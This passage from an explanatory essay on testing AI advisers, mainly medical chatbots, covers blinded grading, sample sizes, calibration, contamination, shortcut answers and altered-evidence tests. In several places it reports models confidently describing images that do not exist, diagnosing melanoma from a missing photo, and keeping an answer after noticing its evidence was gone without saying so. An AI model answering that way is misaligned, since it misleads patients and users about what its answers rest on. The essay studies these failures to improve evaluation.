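Researchers at Stanford University carried out most of these steps in the 1970s, when they tested MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on treating infections. Unlike an LLM, MYCIN relied on specialists' knowledge that its developers had written into it piece by piece. In an earlier test on blood infections, the graders had known which advice was MYCIN's and had disagreed with each other about the best treatment, so the encouraging result was hard to interpret. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) describes a second test in which the graders did not know which advice was MYCIN's, so they could not favour the program. This was especially important because some of MYCIN's developers were among the study's authors.

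The task was to choose drugs for patients with meningitis, a dangerous inflammation around the brain, before the laboratory had identified the cause. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked or what information it contained about meningitis picked ten difficult cases from a county hospital's records. He had to include at least one case each of bacterial, viral, fungal and tuberculous meningitis. The researchers ran MYCIN on a written summary of each case without changing the program.

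Five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow, a junior doctor and a medical student received the same summaries. All eight could use textbooks and take as long as they liked, so MYCIN faced a strong baseline. Their prescriptions, MYCIN's and the treatment the patient had actually received made ten per case.

Eight specialists from other institutions then each wrote down their own treatment for every case before judging the ten prescriptions, which came in random order and a standard format. The specialists did not know that one of the prescribers was a computer program.

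| Prescriber | Share of 80 ratings that were "acceptable" | Cases (of 10) where most graders accepted the prescription | Cases (of 10) where the drugs missed a treatable infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Five Stanford specialists | 42.5% to 62.5% | 3 to 5 | 0 or 1 each |
| Research fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Patients' own doctors | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Junior doctor | 45% | 3 | 1 |
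| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

The last column is a second check that did not depend on the graders' opinions, because the laboratory had later identified the cause of each infection.

These results support the claim that MYCIN chose drugs for difficult meningitis cases about as well as Stanford's specialists. They do not show that it was better, because it received 52 acceptable ratings out of 80 while the best specialist received 50, and all 80 ratings concern the same ten cases. The results also do not show how well MYCIN would choose drugs for other diseases.

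MYCIN's 65 per cent would have looked poor without the specialists' average of 55.5 per cent, which suggests that the cases were hard and the graders strict. In one case, four graders would have given penicillin alone, as MYCIN did, and the other four rejected its prescription because they wanted a second drug as well. No physicians answered the questions in the chatbot competition. The press release describes the chatbots' error rate as roughly double that of human physicians, but the physicians' figure comes from other questions, which may have been easier or harder. The BMJ Open audit compared chatbots only with one another, so it doesn't show whether a web search would have served a user better.

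Hiding the author from graders still matters, because Shekar and colleagues found that medical experts rated AI answers significantly higher when they did not know the source. Hiding the author is harder now than in 1979, when the answers were lists of drugs that looked much the same whoever wrote them. Many graders would recognise a chatbot's long, tidy paragraphs. A tester can have someone rewrite the human and AI answers in one format, as long as a second person checks that the rewriting has not corrected or introduced errors.

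Yu and colleagues did not claim their test settled whether doctors should use MYCIN. They listed its acceptability to practising physicians and its effect on patients' care as open questions. MYCIN had evidence of competence before evidence of acceptance, whereas today's chatbots usually have evidence of acceptance first.

### How many cases are enough

A test uses a sample of cases, so luck affects the score. An adviser that gets 90 out of 100 right might get 86 or 93 on another hundred questions of the same kind. A 95% confidence interval shows how wide this uncertainty is. If many testers each drew a fresh sample and calculated an interval in this way, about 95 per cent of their intervals would contain the adviser's true rate. One good formula, which the statistician Edwin Wilson proposed, is

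interval = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of correct answers, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 90 right out of 100, the interval is (0.9192 ± 0.0619) ÷ 1.0384, or about 83 to 94 per cent. For 900 right out of 1,000, it is 88 to 92 per cent. Ten times as many cases only narrow the interval to about a third of its width.

A hundred test cases are often too few to support the claim a seller wants to make. If the claim is that an adviser is right at least 95 per cent of the time, even 99 right answers out of 100 would not quite establish it, because the confidence interval would run from 94.5 to 99.8 per cent.

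Small numbers also make rankings unreliable. Among Mingole and colleagues' chatbots, Llama3-8b came last with 50 per cent accuracy, but that was three answers out of six, and the interval runs from 19 to 81 per cent. In the BMJ Open audit, The Straits Times gives the share of problematic answers as 58 per cent for Grok, 52 per cent for ChatGPT and 50 per cent for Meta AI. With 50 answers each, Grok's interval alone runs from 44 to 71 per cent, so the order of the three could easily be chance. (BMJ Group attaches the 58 per cent to Grok's *highly* problematic answers, which is hard to reconcile with its statement that the quality of the five chatbots' answers did not differ significantly.)

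Rare errors need many more cases. Suppose a tester finds no serious error in n cases and wants to know how high the true rate r could still be. The chance of n cases in a row without an error is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that the result does not rule out:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r is roughly 3 ÷ n

A tester who finds no serious errors in 300 cases can conclude only that the rate of serious errors is probably below about 1 per cent. An adviser with a true rate of exactly 1 per cent would still get through 300 cases without a serious error about one time in twenty. If it answered 100,000 such questions a month, it would make about 1,000 serious errors.

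A recent study of answers about a wrist injury, *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, found inaccurate or misleading statements in four of 11 answers from Copilot and four of 11 from Gemini 3.5 Flash. It found none in the 11 answers each from ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity. By the same calculation, 11 error-free answers rule out only error rates above about 24 per cent, and MYCIN's perfect record on ten treatable infections rules out only rates above about 26 per cent.

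A tester would need about 30,000 cases without a serious error to bring the bound down to one in 10,000, and few panels of doctors could grade that many. The doctors' time is better spent on a stress test like the BMJ Open audit, which concentrates on cases where serious errors are likely. A serious error it provokes is real, even though the test cannot measure how often ordinary users would encounter it.

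None of these intervals accounts for badly chosen cases. If an adviser scores 98 per cent on 10,000 examination questions, the interval around that score is very narrow, but the adviser may score very differently on questions from worried parents. The intervals are also too narrow when answers are not independent. The BMJ Open audit has 250 answers but only 50 questions, and if one question misleads all five chatbots for the same reason, those five bad answers provide little more information than one.

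### Counting errors by the harm they do

Suppose 1,000 people describe their symptoms to a triage adviser, which decides how soon each of them needs care, and 50 of them need urgent treatment. An adviser that always replies "not urgent" will miss all 50 emergencies but still be right 950 times and score 95 per cent.

Two other measures expose this.

sensitivity = urgent cases that the adviser calls urgent ÷ all urgent cases

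specificity = non-urgent cases that the adviser calls not urgent ÷ all non-urgent cases

The table compares this adviser with one that always replies "urgent" and a third that distinguishes the cases, though imperfectly. All the figures are invented.

| Adviser | Emergencies missed (of 50) | False alarms (of 950) | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "not urgent" | 50 | 0 | 95% | 0% | 100% |
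| Always "urgent" | 0 | 950 | 5% | 100% | 0% |
| Distinguishes the cases | 5 | 95 | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The third adviser is the only one worth consulting, although its accuracy is lower than that of the first.

Sensitivity alone can mislead too, because an adviser can always increase it by raising more alarms. The doctors who treated the meningitis patients at the county hospital covered every treatable infection, just as MYCIN did. But they prescribed two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough. Yu and colleagues accept that prescribing extra drugs is sometimes reasonable, since a doctor can stop them once the laboratory has identified the cause, but the extra drugs can have toxic effects.

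How to trade missed emergencies against false alarms depends on how bad each is. Suppose a missed emergency does as much harm as k needless visits to hospital. The first adviser then does 50k units of harm per 1,000 people, the second does 950, and the third does 5k + 95. The third adviser does less harm than the first if k is more than about 2, which nearly everyone would accept. If k is more than 171, sending everybody to hospital does less harm than using the third adviser. Reasonable people could disagree about the value of k, including whether it lies between those limits, and a hospital with no free beds might well choose a lower figure than a patient would. The tester should set k before she sees the results, or she may choose a value that favours the adviser she likes.

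A large test may still include too few emergencies to estimate sensitivity (the share of emergencies the adviser catches) precisely. A random sample of 300 people would include only about 15 emergencies. Even if the adviser caught all 15, it might still miss up to 18 per cent of emergencies in real use. Testers can add extra emergencies, report sensitivity and specificity separately, and use both, along with the share of emergencies in real use, to calculate the overall error rate.

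Published audits of chatbots have begun to count harmful errors separately from other errors, and a model that makes fewer errors overall does not always make fewer harmful ones. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* summarises an earlier study by Draelos and colleagues of four models' replies to patients' questions. Problematic replies ranged from 21.6 per cent for Claude to 43.2 per cent for Llama, and unsafe replies ranged from 5 per cent for Claude to 13 per cent for both Llama and GPT-4o. GPT-4o gave fewer problematic replies than Llama but was no safer. The wrist study found inaccurate statements in eight of its 44 answers but no potentially harmful advice.

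Even a subject that seems harmless can include a few dangerous cases. *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses* reports on 290 answers from five chatbots to 58 questions about vegetarian and vegan diets. The information was broadly useful, but every chatbot produced some potentially harmful content. The study warns against reducing performance to a single score, and argues that what matters is whether a chatbot recognises when an ordinary question about food becomes one of clinical safety. A tester could measure this sensitivity by including enough questions from people for whom a general answer would be risky.

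### Calibration and the Brier score

An adviser that is right 60 per cent of the time can still be useful if it makes clear which answers to rely on. This requires good calibration, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 90 per cent of the answers it gives with 90 per cent confidence should be correct.

The Brier score, a measure that comes from weather forecasting, is the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome.

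Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The score is the average squared gap between the adviser's stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect. Suppose an adviser states 90 per cent confidence in every answer and is right 60 per cent of the time. The gap is 0.1 for each right answer and 0.9 for each wrong one, so its score is 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33. If it had stated 60 per cent for the same answers, it would have scored 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. The overconfident adviser also does worse than one that always states 50 per cent, which scores 0.25 however many answers it gets right.

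If an adviser states probability p for a group of answers and a share q of them prove right, its score for that group is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first part is the penalty for poor calibration. In the example it is (0.9 − 0.6)², or 0.09, which is the difference between 0.33 and 0.24. It is zero only when p equals q, so an adviser cannot improve its expected score by exaggerating its confidence or by hedging. That makes the Brier score a better target for developers than approval from users, who tend to favour assertive answers.

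Good calibration alone is not enough. Suppose a second adviser is also right 60 per cent of the time overall, but states 95 per cent for half its answers and 25 per cent for the other half, and both figures are accurate. Both advisers are perfectly calibrated, yet the second scores about 0.12, half as much as the one that always stated 60 per cent. The second adviser's user knows which answers she can act on and which to take to a specialist, whereas she would have to check every answer from the first.

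Chatbots usually express confidence in words rather than numbers, if they express it at all. The BMJ Open audit found that the answers were consistently confident, with few caveats, and that the chatbots refused only two of the 250 questions. A tester can ask an adviser to attach a probability to each answer, but this measures the calibration of a number that ordinary users never see. To test what users do see, the tester could ask readers who don't know the subject to judge how certain each answer sounds, then compare their judgements with how often the answers were right. Each level of confidence needs a large group of answers, because a well-calibrated adviser that gives 20 answers at 90 per cent confidence could easily get 15 or all 20 right by chance.

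### Testing again after an update

A test result applies only to the version of the adviser that was tested. By October 2026, the BMJ Open audit's chatbots were 20 months out of date, and the competition's about two years. The wrist study tested much newer models and found inaccuracies in 18 per cent of answers, compared with 24 per cent in the competition, but this difference is not evidence of progress because the questions, graders and pass marks were all different. To measure progress, a tester has to put the same questions to the old and new versions and have the same graders judge both.

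Changes expected to improve an adviser sometimes don't. Mingole and colleagues built a second version of each of their four chatbots that looked up relevant passages in a medical school's textbooks and guidelines before answering. They showed seven medical professionals and students pairs of answers, one from each version, without saying which was which. The panel preferred the original version of Gemini in 136 of 140 pairs and the original version of Llama in all six. It had no clear preference between the versions of the two ChatGPT models. Only one panel member was a board-certified physician, and a preference is not a check against known answers. Still, a company that added the textbooks and kept quoting its old test results would be taking a considerable risk.

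An overall score can hide what an update has changed. Suppose, with invented figures, that the old version answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and the new one answers 910. The new version may have corrected 50 wrong answers and introduced 40 new errors. If the 50 were about hay fever and some of the 40 were about chest pain, the update has made the adviser more dangerous despite its higher score. The tester should therefore review the answers that changed from right to wrong, which is far less work than grading everything again. Each test should also include some new questions, in case the developer has trained the latest version on the old ones.

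## What a high test score leaves open

A carefully run test can still measure the wrong thing. eMarketer's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that Google's Gemini answered 97.4 per cent of a set of US medical licensing questions correctly. A human candidate with that score would pass easily. Whether the score is evidence that Gemini could do a doctor's job depends on the test's construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. Adding more questions of the same kind does not improve construct validity.

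### From passing the exam to doing the job

The step from "it passes the professional exam" to "it is a competent professional" needs three premises:

1. The exam questions are a fair sample of what the job requires.
2. The score comes from the ability that the exam is meant to test.
3. That ability carries over to cases that were not in the exam.

A high score is fairly good evidence that a human candidate is competent, partly because hardly anyone can memorise every question in circulation, so passing usually takes some understanding. Human abilities also tend to develop together. Someone who can pick the right drug from a list of five has usually spent years in hospitals and can also ask a patient what else she is taking. The exam can leave that skill out because nearly everyone who passes has it.

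An LLM may have already read the test questions and their answers, and its abilities come in different combinations from a person's. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) gives the example of AIME, a mathematics exam taken without a calculator, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. A person who can solve these problems can usually handle larger numbers too, given more time. LLMs struggle with larger numbers, so a model's exam score would not predict how well it handles them.

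The likelihood ratio from the first section shows how this changes the value of a pass. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 95 per cent of competent human candidates pass an exam and 10 per cent of incompetent ones do. A pass then has a ratio of 9.5, and someone who started at even odds ends up 90 per cent confident that the candidate is competent. If 95 per cent of competent models and 60 per cent of incompetent ones pass the same exam, the ratio is about 1.6 and the confidence 61 per cent. The same exam can therefore be much weaker evidence of competence in a model than in a person.

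Developers often don't check whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues worked with 29 expert reviewers to examine 445 benchmarks (standard tests for comparing LLMs) from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 38 per cent took at least some of their questions from human exams or other existing sources, and fewer than 10 per cent used complete real-world tasks. Only 53 per cent came with any evidence of construct validity. These percentages are approximate, because reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately. The benchmarks that came without evidence of validity may still be valid.

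### Questions the model has already seen

Contamination means that test questions were in the text the model learned from. This is hard to avoid with a published exam, because people discuss the questions online. If m is the share of questions whose answers the model has memorised, and a is its accuracy on the rest, then

score = m + (1 − m) × a

A model can score 90 per cent by memorising half the answers and getting 80 per cent of the rest right, or by memorising 80 per cent and getting only half of the rest right. Outsiders rarely know what share a model memorised, because developers seldom publish their training text.

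A tester can check whether a model has memorised answers by using new or private questions. If the model does much worse on these than on published questions of the same difficulty, it had probably memorised some answers. *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026) introduces MedEvalArena, a medical benchmark that can be regenerated to test new models on new questions.

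Testing a model on new questions can show that it memorised the old answers, but not that it learned the habits of the people who wrote the benchmark, because those habits reappear in every new question they write. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) found that models became significantly more accurate when the prompt mentioned the benchmark's name, which adds no medical information.

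### Answers that do not need the evidence

A shortcut is a way to reach the right answer without the ability the question is meant to test. A tester can check for one by removing the information the answer should depend on. If the model still scores well above chance, it is using something other than that information.

*PersianMedQA* (2025) reports a test in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash saw the four options for each medical question but not the question itself. It chose correctly 35.6 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing. It reached 46.8 per cent on medical ethics, where an option that mentions informed consent is more likely to be right than one that recommends keeping information from the patient.

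*The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) reports tests of models on picture questions from two medical journals, with and without the pictures. Without them, OpenAI's GPT-5 fell from 86.6 to 82.9 per cent on questions from JAMA and from 80.9 to 67.6 per cent on questions from the New England Journal of Medicine. The scores without pictures are weaker evidence against the model than they may seem, because many of the questions describe the patient in detail, and clinicians who reviewed the JAMA questions judged that most could be answered from the text.

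The researchers therefore picked out NEJM questions that could not be answered without the picture. Each had five options, so guessing would score 20 per cent. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 scored 37 to 38 per cent without the pictures and 62 to 67 per cent with them. The older GPT-4o had the lowest score without the pictures, 3.4 per cent, because it mostly declined to answer, which was the right thing to do.

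When the researchers replaced all four wrong options with other plausible ones, GPT-5's accuracy without pictures fell to 20 per cent, the rate expected from guessing. Its accuracy with pictures rose to 91 per cent. So the original wrong options had helped GPT-5 find the right answer without the picture, but it could also use a picture when it had one.

Asadi and colleagues repeated the image-removal test on newer models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, using six benchmarks, three of them medical. Without the images, the models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their accuracy on average. Luck explains some of this but can hardly explain most of it, since a model that scores 70 per cent with images and 20 per cent by guessing would keep only 29 per cent of its accuracy by luck alone.

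The models also seldom mentioned that anything was missing. In a separate test with 20 kinds of visual question, they confidently described images that did not exist more than 60 per cent of the time on average. When Gemini 3 Pro was asked to make diagnoses from missing images, it tended to diagnose disease, and melanoma was among its most common answers for skin. Someone whose photograph of a mole failed to upload could therefore be given a diagnosis of melanoma.

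Their last experiment shows why testing a model on new questions is not enough to establish competence. They took a small text-only model, Qwen 2.5, and trained it on the public questions from ReXVQA, a large benchmark about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On questions held back from training, it beat every leading model they compared it with and outscored radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average. Qwen 2.5 came out a year before the benchmark, so it had probably not seen the test questions. It had learned which answers tend to go with which wording, so its high score was not evidence that it could read an X-ray.

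### Changing the right answer

A tester can also leave all the information in place and change which answer is correct. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 multiple-choice questions from the medical benchmark MedQA and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked the altered questions and confirmed that the new option was correct in 68. The patient's condition had not changed, so a model that had identified the right treatment should have detected that it was no longer among the options.

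All six models did worse. DeepSeek-R1 went from 63 correct answers out of 68 to 57, OpenAI's o3-mini from 65 to 54, and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B from 55 to 29. The smallest drops were for R1 and o3-mini, the only two models built to reason at length before answering. Bedi and colleagues conclude that the models were relying on familiar patterns rather than reasoning through the case.

*LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) offers another explanation, that a model picks whichever option seems least wrong. This works when the right answer is listed but fails when it isn't, even on subjects where the model is competent. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) found a similar fall in accuracy, from about 63 to 28.5 per cent, when "None of the above" was correct. Further training aimed at the problem brought accuracy back to 57.7 per cent. If such training mostly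 teaches a model how to handle that option, then much of the original fall came from mishandling it rather than from a lack of subject knowledge.

We also don't know how far doctors' scores would fall, because Bedi and colleagues didn't test any doctors. *A recent evaluation on the performance of LLMs on radiation oncology physics* (2024) used a similar exam but did not give it to people, because they would soon notice that "None of the above" was always right. The experiment by Bedi and colleagues is therefore good evidence that the original scores depended on the form of the questions, but weaker evidence about the models' medical reasoning. The six models they tested are also old by now.

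Shuffling the options avoids this difficulty, because the correct answer stays on the list. *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026) reports that a medical model changed 59.1 per cent of its answers when the same options came in a different order, which nothing about a patient could justify. Not every model has this weakness. On the NEJM questions that needed a picture, GPT-5 with the picture scored 66 per cent before the options were shuffled and slightly higher, 71 per cent, afterwards.

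Changing a fact that should decide the case is more informative. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* reports another test in which the researchers kept the wording of NEJM questions but swapped the picture for one that supported a different option. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83 to 52 per cent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 81 to 47.5. This seems to me the most worrying of these results, because doctors often see two patients with the same complaint and different scans.

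### What the exam leaves out

Patients don't give an adviser a list of possible answers to choose from. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested twelve models, including Qwen 3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on medical questions with and without answer options. Without the options, average accuracy fell from 82.3 to 50.9 per cent and every model did significantly worse, though larger models may lose less. If each question had four options, a model that knew 76 per cent of the answers and guessed the rest would score 82 per cent, so guessing would account for about 6 of the 31 points. The rest presumably came from recognising an answer the model could not have produced, or from ruling out the others.

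Doing well in an exam and doing well in a conversation are also different skills. In the study that eMarketer describes, Gemini scored highest on the licensing questions, but OpenAI's GPT led in open-ended medical conversations, with 88.0 per cent to Gemini's 79.3. OpenEvidence, a specialised clinical tool, scored 89.6 per cent on the licensing questions and 62.6 per cent in the conversations. The two tests use different scales, so the size of that drop means little, but the change in ranking matters to anyone using exam scores to choose a model that will talk to patients.

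To cover a whole job, a tester needs a list of what the job involves. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) provides a list for medicine that clinicians have checked. The list's five categories include making decisions about diagnosis and treatment, which is mainly what a licensing exam covers, as well as writing clinical notes and communicating with patients.

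The people in the test matter as much as the tasks. Epic's sepsis model ranked patients well in some hospitals and no better than chance in others, although its task was the same everywhere. To claim that an adviser works for children, or for people writing in a second language, a tester has to include enough people from each group to report their results separately.

### Pairing each question with altered evidence

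*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, October 2026) combines several of these checks into one method for testing AI scientists, meaning LLMs that receive a question and a dataset, write and run their own analysis, and report an answer. A correct answer should come from analysing the data, but the model may instead have recalled it or ruled out the alternatives.

Zhang and Li point out that studying a single run, however closely, cannot show whether a model's answer depends on the evidence. Two models could carry out the same steps and give the same answer on the original data, yet respond differently if the data changed. So they make several versions of each dataset. One contains only irrelevant changes, such as a new order of rows, and the model's answer should stay the same. Another lacks the evidence for the answer, so the model should change its answer or say that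 the data are inconclusive. In a third, the evidence points to a different option, and the model should choose that option. They use a simple statistic, chosen in advance, to confirm what each version supports.

One question is which gene researchers used to identify endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The options are PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 and PAX7. The data show how active each gene is in each cell, and PECAM1 is distinctively active in the endothelial cells.

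| Version of the data | What the data support | What the 16 runs answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | PECAM1 | PECAM1 in all 16 |
| Rows shuffled, labels renamed | PECAM1 | PECAM1 in all 16 |
| PECAM1 deleted | No answer | PECAM1 in all 16, of which 3 said the data could not decide |
| Values of PECAM1 and PAX7 swapped | PAX7 | PAX7 in 5, PECAM1 in 11 |

An ordinary benchmark would mark all 16 runs correct. Zhang and Li's stricter measure, evidence-grounded accuracy, counts a run only if the model answers correctly on the original data, reacts when the evidence is removed and follows the evidence when it is reversed. Only 3 of the 16 runs meet this standard. In one of the other 13, Claude Opus 5.5 noticed that PECAM1 was missing from the data and chose it anyway as "the only option left".

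They ran the same procedure on 18 questions from BAISBench, a biology benchmark.

| Model | Accuracy with the data | Accuracy without any data | Followed reversed evidence | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
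| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |

Haiku, the least accurate of the five, did best on the stricter measure. Part of its lead came from runs in which it changed its answer when the evidence disappeared but gave no indication that anything was missing. If a run counts only when the response states that evidence is missing, every model scores between 17 and 28 per cent.

The models could analyse the data when they had to. In ten questions about genes, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes throughout. Accuracy without data fell from 87 to 27 per cent, close to chance, but accuracy with data hardly changed. The share of runs in which the Claude models followed reversed evidence rose from 58 to 93 per cent. Apparently their prior knowledge of the genes had been overriding the data.

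One can object that the models were sometimes right to ignore the data. PECAM1 is a well-known marker of endothelial cells, and a biologist whose data pointed to PAX7 might suspect a mislabelled file. The question is also which gene researchers *used*, and deleting a gene from a file does not change that. Zhang and Li reply that most runs that kept the old answer never mentioned a conflict, and that models followed reversals that looked biologically ordinary only slightly more often, 67 per cent of the time. The reply is fair, because a biologist who suspected an error would say so. The models' answers when evidence was missing count less against them, because they had to choose one of the options. When Zhang and Li added an option saying that the data were insufficient, the credit for the old answer fell by more than half. The study is also small. Only 22 of the benchmark's 193 questions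 had an answer that a simple statistic could settle, and Zhang and Li dropped four of those because the original data did not support the official answer.

The same method works for ordinary advice. Suppose a tester asks a legal chatbot whether someone can reopen a case that a court dismissed with prejudice, as Dela Torre's was. Changing the insurer's name should not change the advice. If the tester leaves out how the court dismissed the case, the chatbot should ask, or explain that the answer depends on it. If the tester changes "with prejudice" to "without prejudice", which usually allows a person to file again, the advice should change too. A chatbot that says no every time gets Dela Torre's case right without using the fact that decided it.

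### Does it matter how the adviser gets there?

Someone could reply that none of this matters if the answers are right. This is consistent with the definition of competence used here, under which an adviser is competent if it is reliable on new cases like those it will meet in use, whether it reasons, remembers or exploits patterns that no doctor has noticed. Grundmann's Max counted as a competent adviser on mathematics under this definition, although his friend did all the work. Human experts also rely on pattern recognition and often can't explain how they reached a diagnosis.

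The reply holds only if the test cases are "like those it will meet in use". The text-only model that beat radiologists was reliable on new questions, but those questions came from the same benchmark and contained the same clues. Hospital X-rays don't come with a written question and a set of options that give the answer away. A representative test would have shown that the model wasn't competent, without anyone having to examine how it worked.

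The reply is also strongest when the shortcut will keep working. A chatbot that has memorized which common medicines are unsafe together doesn't need to derive the answer from chemistry, and can rely on memory until the guidance changes. The reply is weaker when people consult the adviser because their own evidence might be unusual. A scientist runs an experiment in case the result differs from the textbook, and a doctor orders a scan in case the patient isn't typical. An adviser that always gives the typical answer will be right most of the time but useless in the unusual cases they are checking for.

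In principle, a representative test would also catch this fault, but it might need to be very large if the exceptions are as rare as emergencies in triage. A tester who changes the decisive fact in each of 100 ordinary cases would find the fault in an afternoon, though she would not learn how often it harms users.

Her altered cases have to be believable, though. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of such tests, warns that the tests can diverge from clinical reality. A model may get a question wrong because one option is "None of the other answers", but no patient will ask it to handle that. Giving the same diagnosis after the tester swaps in another patient's scan is a failure at the job itself, and a high score on the original questions does not make up for it.

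## Judging advice when no answer is known

Changing the decisive fact in a case is a useful test only if the tester knows the new right answer, and often nobody does. Someone who asks whether to move her pension into shares, or whether to spend two years on a research idea, wants an answer that no expert can look up. The tester can still wait for the outcome, ask experts to judge the advice, look for contradictions between the adviser's answers, or check the parts of an answer that are verifiable today.

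### Waiting for the outcome

Forecasts are the easiest of these answers to judge, because anyone can score them after the event with a rule such as the Brier score. The forecaster also can't have memorised an answer that didn't yet exist. For this reason, the research organisation Epoch AI sees no risk of contamination in ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's continuously updated test of AI forecasting.

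AI systems have recently become very good at such tests. The forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) compares AI systems (bots) with its ordinary users and with a selected group of professional forecasters (Pros). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores of a team of bots against a team of Pros in six contests, where a score of zero would mean that the teams did equally well.

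| Contest | Bot team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The p-value for the latest contest was 0.935, which means that if the teams were equally good, luck would produce a gap at least this large about 94 times in 100. Judging from the p-value, the true gap could plausibly be about six points in either direction, so the result does not prove that the teams are equally good. The best individual Pros still came out ahead, with four of the ten beating every bot.

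In September 2026, a bot won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* notes that the people who enter are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such wins to exhibition results.

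In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* made a stronger claim. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, and the institute could no longer statistically distinguish several AI systems from them. But it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. It acknowledges that this estimate becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that those superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although superforecasters do better in teams. The objection is sound, though Good Judgment has an interest in making it because it sells superforecasters' predictions.

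It also raises the possibility that AI systems copy prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price works as a probability. Some ForecastBench questions come from these markets. Forecasts from an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Dominus (2026), who writes under a pseudonym, calculated that by 11 August, 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had scored worse than the price they received with the question. After allowing for the number of tests, none had beaten the price.

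The superforecasters had not beaten the price either, so this hardly refutes the claim of parity, but it does matter for the choice of baseline. A user who can see the market price gains little from an adviser that repeats it, however accurate the adviser's record. On a question without a market, the adviser has no price to copy, so a tester who wants to know how it would do there should withhold the price. Profits from betting against the market are better evidence of independent skill. Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch, an AI forecasting company, had gained 6 per cent since June on a $100,000 portfolio by betting where its system disagreed with the price. But that is one portfolio over about three months, and firms that lost money have less reason to publicise their results.

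### From forecasts to advice

Contest questions have precise wording and usually resolve within months. Advice is mostly about what will happen *if* the user does something. A tenant who asks whether to sue her landlord needs to know what will happen if she sues and if she doesn't, but she will see only one of those outcomes.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The institute's researchers expected gradual improvement, but still thought the systems were worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions. A tester can score conditional forecasts by asking a great many conditional questions and keeping only those whose condition comes true.

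Even a perfect conditional forecast can lead to bad advice. Suppose tenants who hire a lawyer lose their cases more often than tenants who don't, because people mostly hire lawyers when the case is hard. An adviser could forecast both rates exactly, but a tenant would be wrong to take them as a reason to go without a lawyer. She needs to know what difference a lawyer would make in her own case, and she can't learn that from the outcome because she will see only the result of the choice she makes.

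The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to address this problem with Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision, and play on to see what difference it makes, so they can check an AI system's causal forecasts directly. The game is much simpler than a lawsuit, but it should at least show whether a system that forecasts well can also distinguish correlation from causation.

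Forecasts over many years raise a different problem, because the results arrive late and may still be weak evidence of which system is better. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, FutureSearch's system gives a 7 per cent chance that the rate of respiratory infections in the United States will halve by 2040. Suppose a rival system gives 20 per cent, and the rate does not halve. FutureSearch's system will have the better score, but only after fourteen years, when nobody will be using either system. Even then, the likelihood ratio in its favour will be only about 1.2, because it gave the actual outcome a probability of 93 per cent and its rival gave it 80.

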